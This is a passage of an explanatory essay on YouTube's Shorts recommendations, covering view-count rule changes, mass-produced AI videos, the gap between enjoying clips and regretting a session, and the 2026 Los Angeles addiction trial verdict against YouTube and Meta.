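The 2025 change to the public view count for Shorts probably didn't affect ranking. YouTube's help page on the change doesn't mention recommendations. But when the company extended the same rule to long videos, podcasts and live streams on August 24, 2026, YouTube (2026) stated that there was "no change to recommendations", which suggests that the ranking of Shorts hadn't changed in 2025 either. The models also learn from records of how long each person watched, and the new public count doesn't alter those records.

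The 2026 rule has less effect on long videos, because most people still click on them, and a click counts as both a view and an engaged view. But if a video starts playing by itself when someone pauses over its thumbnail, it now gets a view at once, and an engaged view if the person lets it run for a few seconds.

### Mass-produced AI videos

Mass production is attractive because each new Short gets a trial. Vollucci said that every Short gets its chance, no matter which channel posts it or how few videos that channel has. Jenny Hoyos, a successful creator who joined Sherman in the interview that PPC Land summarized, said she spends about an hour on each second of a finished video, or some 60 hours on a one-minute clip. If someone with AI tools made 60 clips in that time, and each had a 2% chance of taking off, the chance that at least one would take off is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. Hoyos's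 single clip would need a 70% chance of success to match that.

Sherman has advised against posting many poor clips, saying that no number of posts guarantees success. No single clip is guaranteed to succeed, but his advice matters less to someone who can make another for almost nothing.

The share of YouTube's recommendations that comes from such producers is harder to estimate. The 16 AI channels that YouTube had closed by June 2026 had 4.7 billion views between them, but that total doesn't show how people found the videos. If many of the views came from Shorts after March 2025, the total also includes views from people who swiped away at once.

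Viewers' complaints are weaker evidence. Android Authority's *YouTube's recommendations feel worse in 2026* (2026) describes forums full of people who say that YouTube recommends irrelevant videos or "slop", a common insult for low-quality AI material. The article includes no count of these complaints, and its author had no such trouble with his own recommendations. He advises viewers to like good videos and ignore bad ones. They can ignore a video on the home page, but not in the Shorts feed, where each clip plays until they swipe.

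Researchers could measure the problem by having new accounts swipe through several hundred Shorts and asking people to label each clip without knowing where it came from. They would also need accounts with a viewing history, because what YouTube shows new accounts may differ greatly from what it shows regular viewers.

YouTube has closed channels and promised to adapt its anti-spam systems, and its payment rules may also discourage mass production. Clips that people immediately swipe away don't add to a channel's engaged views, so they earn nothing. According to PPC Land, from February 2027 a channel will need 20 million qualifying views in 90 days to join the Partner Program through Shorts, twice as many as before. That is about 222,000 a day. The higher threshold will also keep out people who make their clips by hand, and PPC Land doesn't connect it with AI videos.

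A producer whose clips hold viewers' attention would pass all these tests except a review of the channel itself. If people watch a generated clip to the end and replay it, the feed's main signals are all favorable.

### Enjoying each clip and regretting the hour

A viewer can be satisfied with every clip and still regret the hour she spent watching, because she compares each clip with other clips but compares the hour with what else she could have done.

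Suppose that she opens the feed at eleven at night. Every ten minutes of clips is worth 5 points to her, and she would give each clip four stars. Lost sleep costs her little at first but more as the night goes on:

| Ten-minute period | Value of the clips | Cost of the lost sleep | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Second | 5 | 4 | +4 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | +3 |
| Fourth | 5 | 8 | 0 |
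| Fifth | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Sixth | 5 | 12 | −12 |

A viewer watches short videos from eleven until midnight and later regrets not stopping after twenty minutes. The last clips are as good as the first, so she rates them just as highly, and all 60 minutes count as valued watchtime. If she had stopped when she should have, only 20 minutes would have counted, so the session she regrets gets the higher score.

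The same thing can happen with long videos, but when a long video ends, the viewer has to choose another or at least let one start. In the feed, she decides about 20 seconds at a time. Losing 20 seconds of sleep never matters much, so she can spend an hour watching without ever deciding to.

Shorts also make it harder to learn from surveys. At the rate assumed earlier for YouTube's surveys, one rating per 3,000 viewings, someone who watched 200 clips a day would rate one about every 15 days. That is far more often than someone who watches ten videos a day, but each rating would still cover only one clip in 3,000. Asking a day later can catch some regrets, but few people will remember one of 200 clips well enough to rate it.

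YouTube says one of its two goals is to maximize long-term viewer satisfaction. A model that counts later visits could detect regret if the regret led people to use the site less. It would miss a viewer who watches for an hour every night and regrets it every morning, because her visits look like those of someone who loves the feed. YouTube could instead ask a sample of viewers whether their whole session was time well spent, and test whether changes to the feed improve the answers.

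Those answers would also need caution, since people may say they should have read a book because that sounds better, then happily choose the clips again. Neither what people choose at night nor how they judge it the next morning is automatically right, but YouTube's main measures contain a lot about the choice and very little about the later judgment.

YouTube also has less financial reason than before to steer people away from the Shorts feed, because it no longer loses advertising money, on average, when viewers in the United States switch from long videos to Shorts. Sundar Pichai told investors in October 2025 that Shorts there earned more revenue per watch hour than traditional ads in YouTube's videos, according to PPC Land's *YouTube creators report drops in Shorts viewership after September algorithm change*.

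### The addiction trial

The Los Angeles case in which Goodrow testified was the first of its kind to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM or Kaley, said she had become addicted to YouTube at six and to Instagram at nine. She testified that using them had made her depressed by the age of ten, led her to self-harm, and damaged her relationships with her family and at school, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site. Doctors diagnosed her with body dysmorphic disorder and social phobia when she was 13.

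Her lawyers argued that YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram, had designed features such as autoplay and endless scrolling to keep people on their apps as long as possible. They focused on design because Section 230, a provision of American law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. AP (2026) reported that both companies repeatedly questioned whether the evidence concerned material covered by Section 230. A recommender is hard to classify as either design or user content because the company designs the ranking but users make the videos.

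Goodrow responded to the internal documents on engagement and the billion-hour goal by saying that YouTube was not designed to maximize time. The company also argued that it is a streaming platform rather than social media. That distinction may matter legally, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about design, because a streaming service can also have autoplay and an endless feed.

In March 2026, the jury found by ten votes to two that negligence by both companies had been a substantial factor in harming her. It also found that they had failed to give adequate warnings. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta's share of the damages was 70%, which leaves YouTube responsible for $900,000 of the first $3 million.

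The verdict is weak evidence about the effects of any one of YouTube's objectives. Kaley turned six in about 2012, when YouTube was switching from clicks to watch time, and she was about 14 when Shorts appeared, so the harms she described had begun before then. YouTube also introduced satisfaction surveys during her years on the site. The jury judged the companies' conduct and the design of their products as a whole, and did not have to decide whether a different ranking formula would have prevented the harms.

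Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied both companies a new trial in early June, and they filed notices of appeal in July. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with Kaley before the trial for undisclosed sums. AP reported that the result could influence thousands of similar lawsuits.
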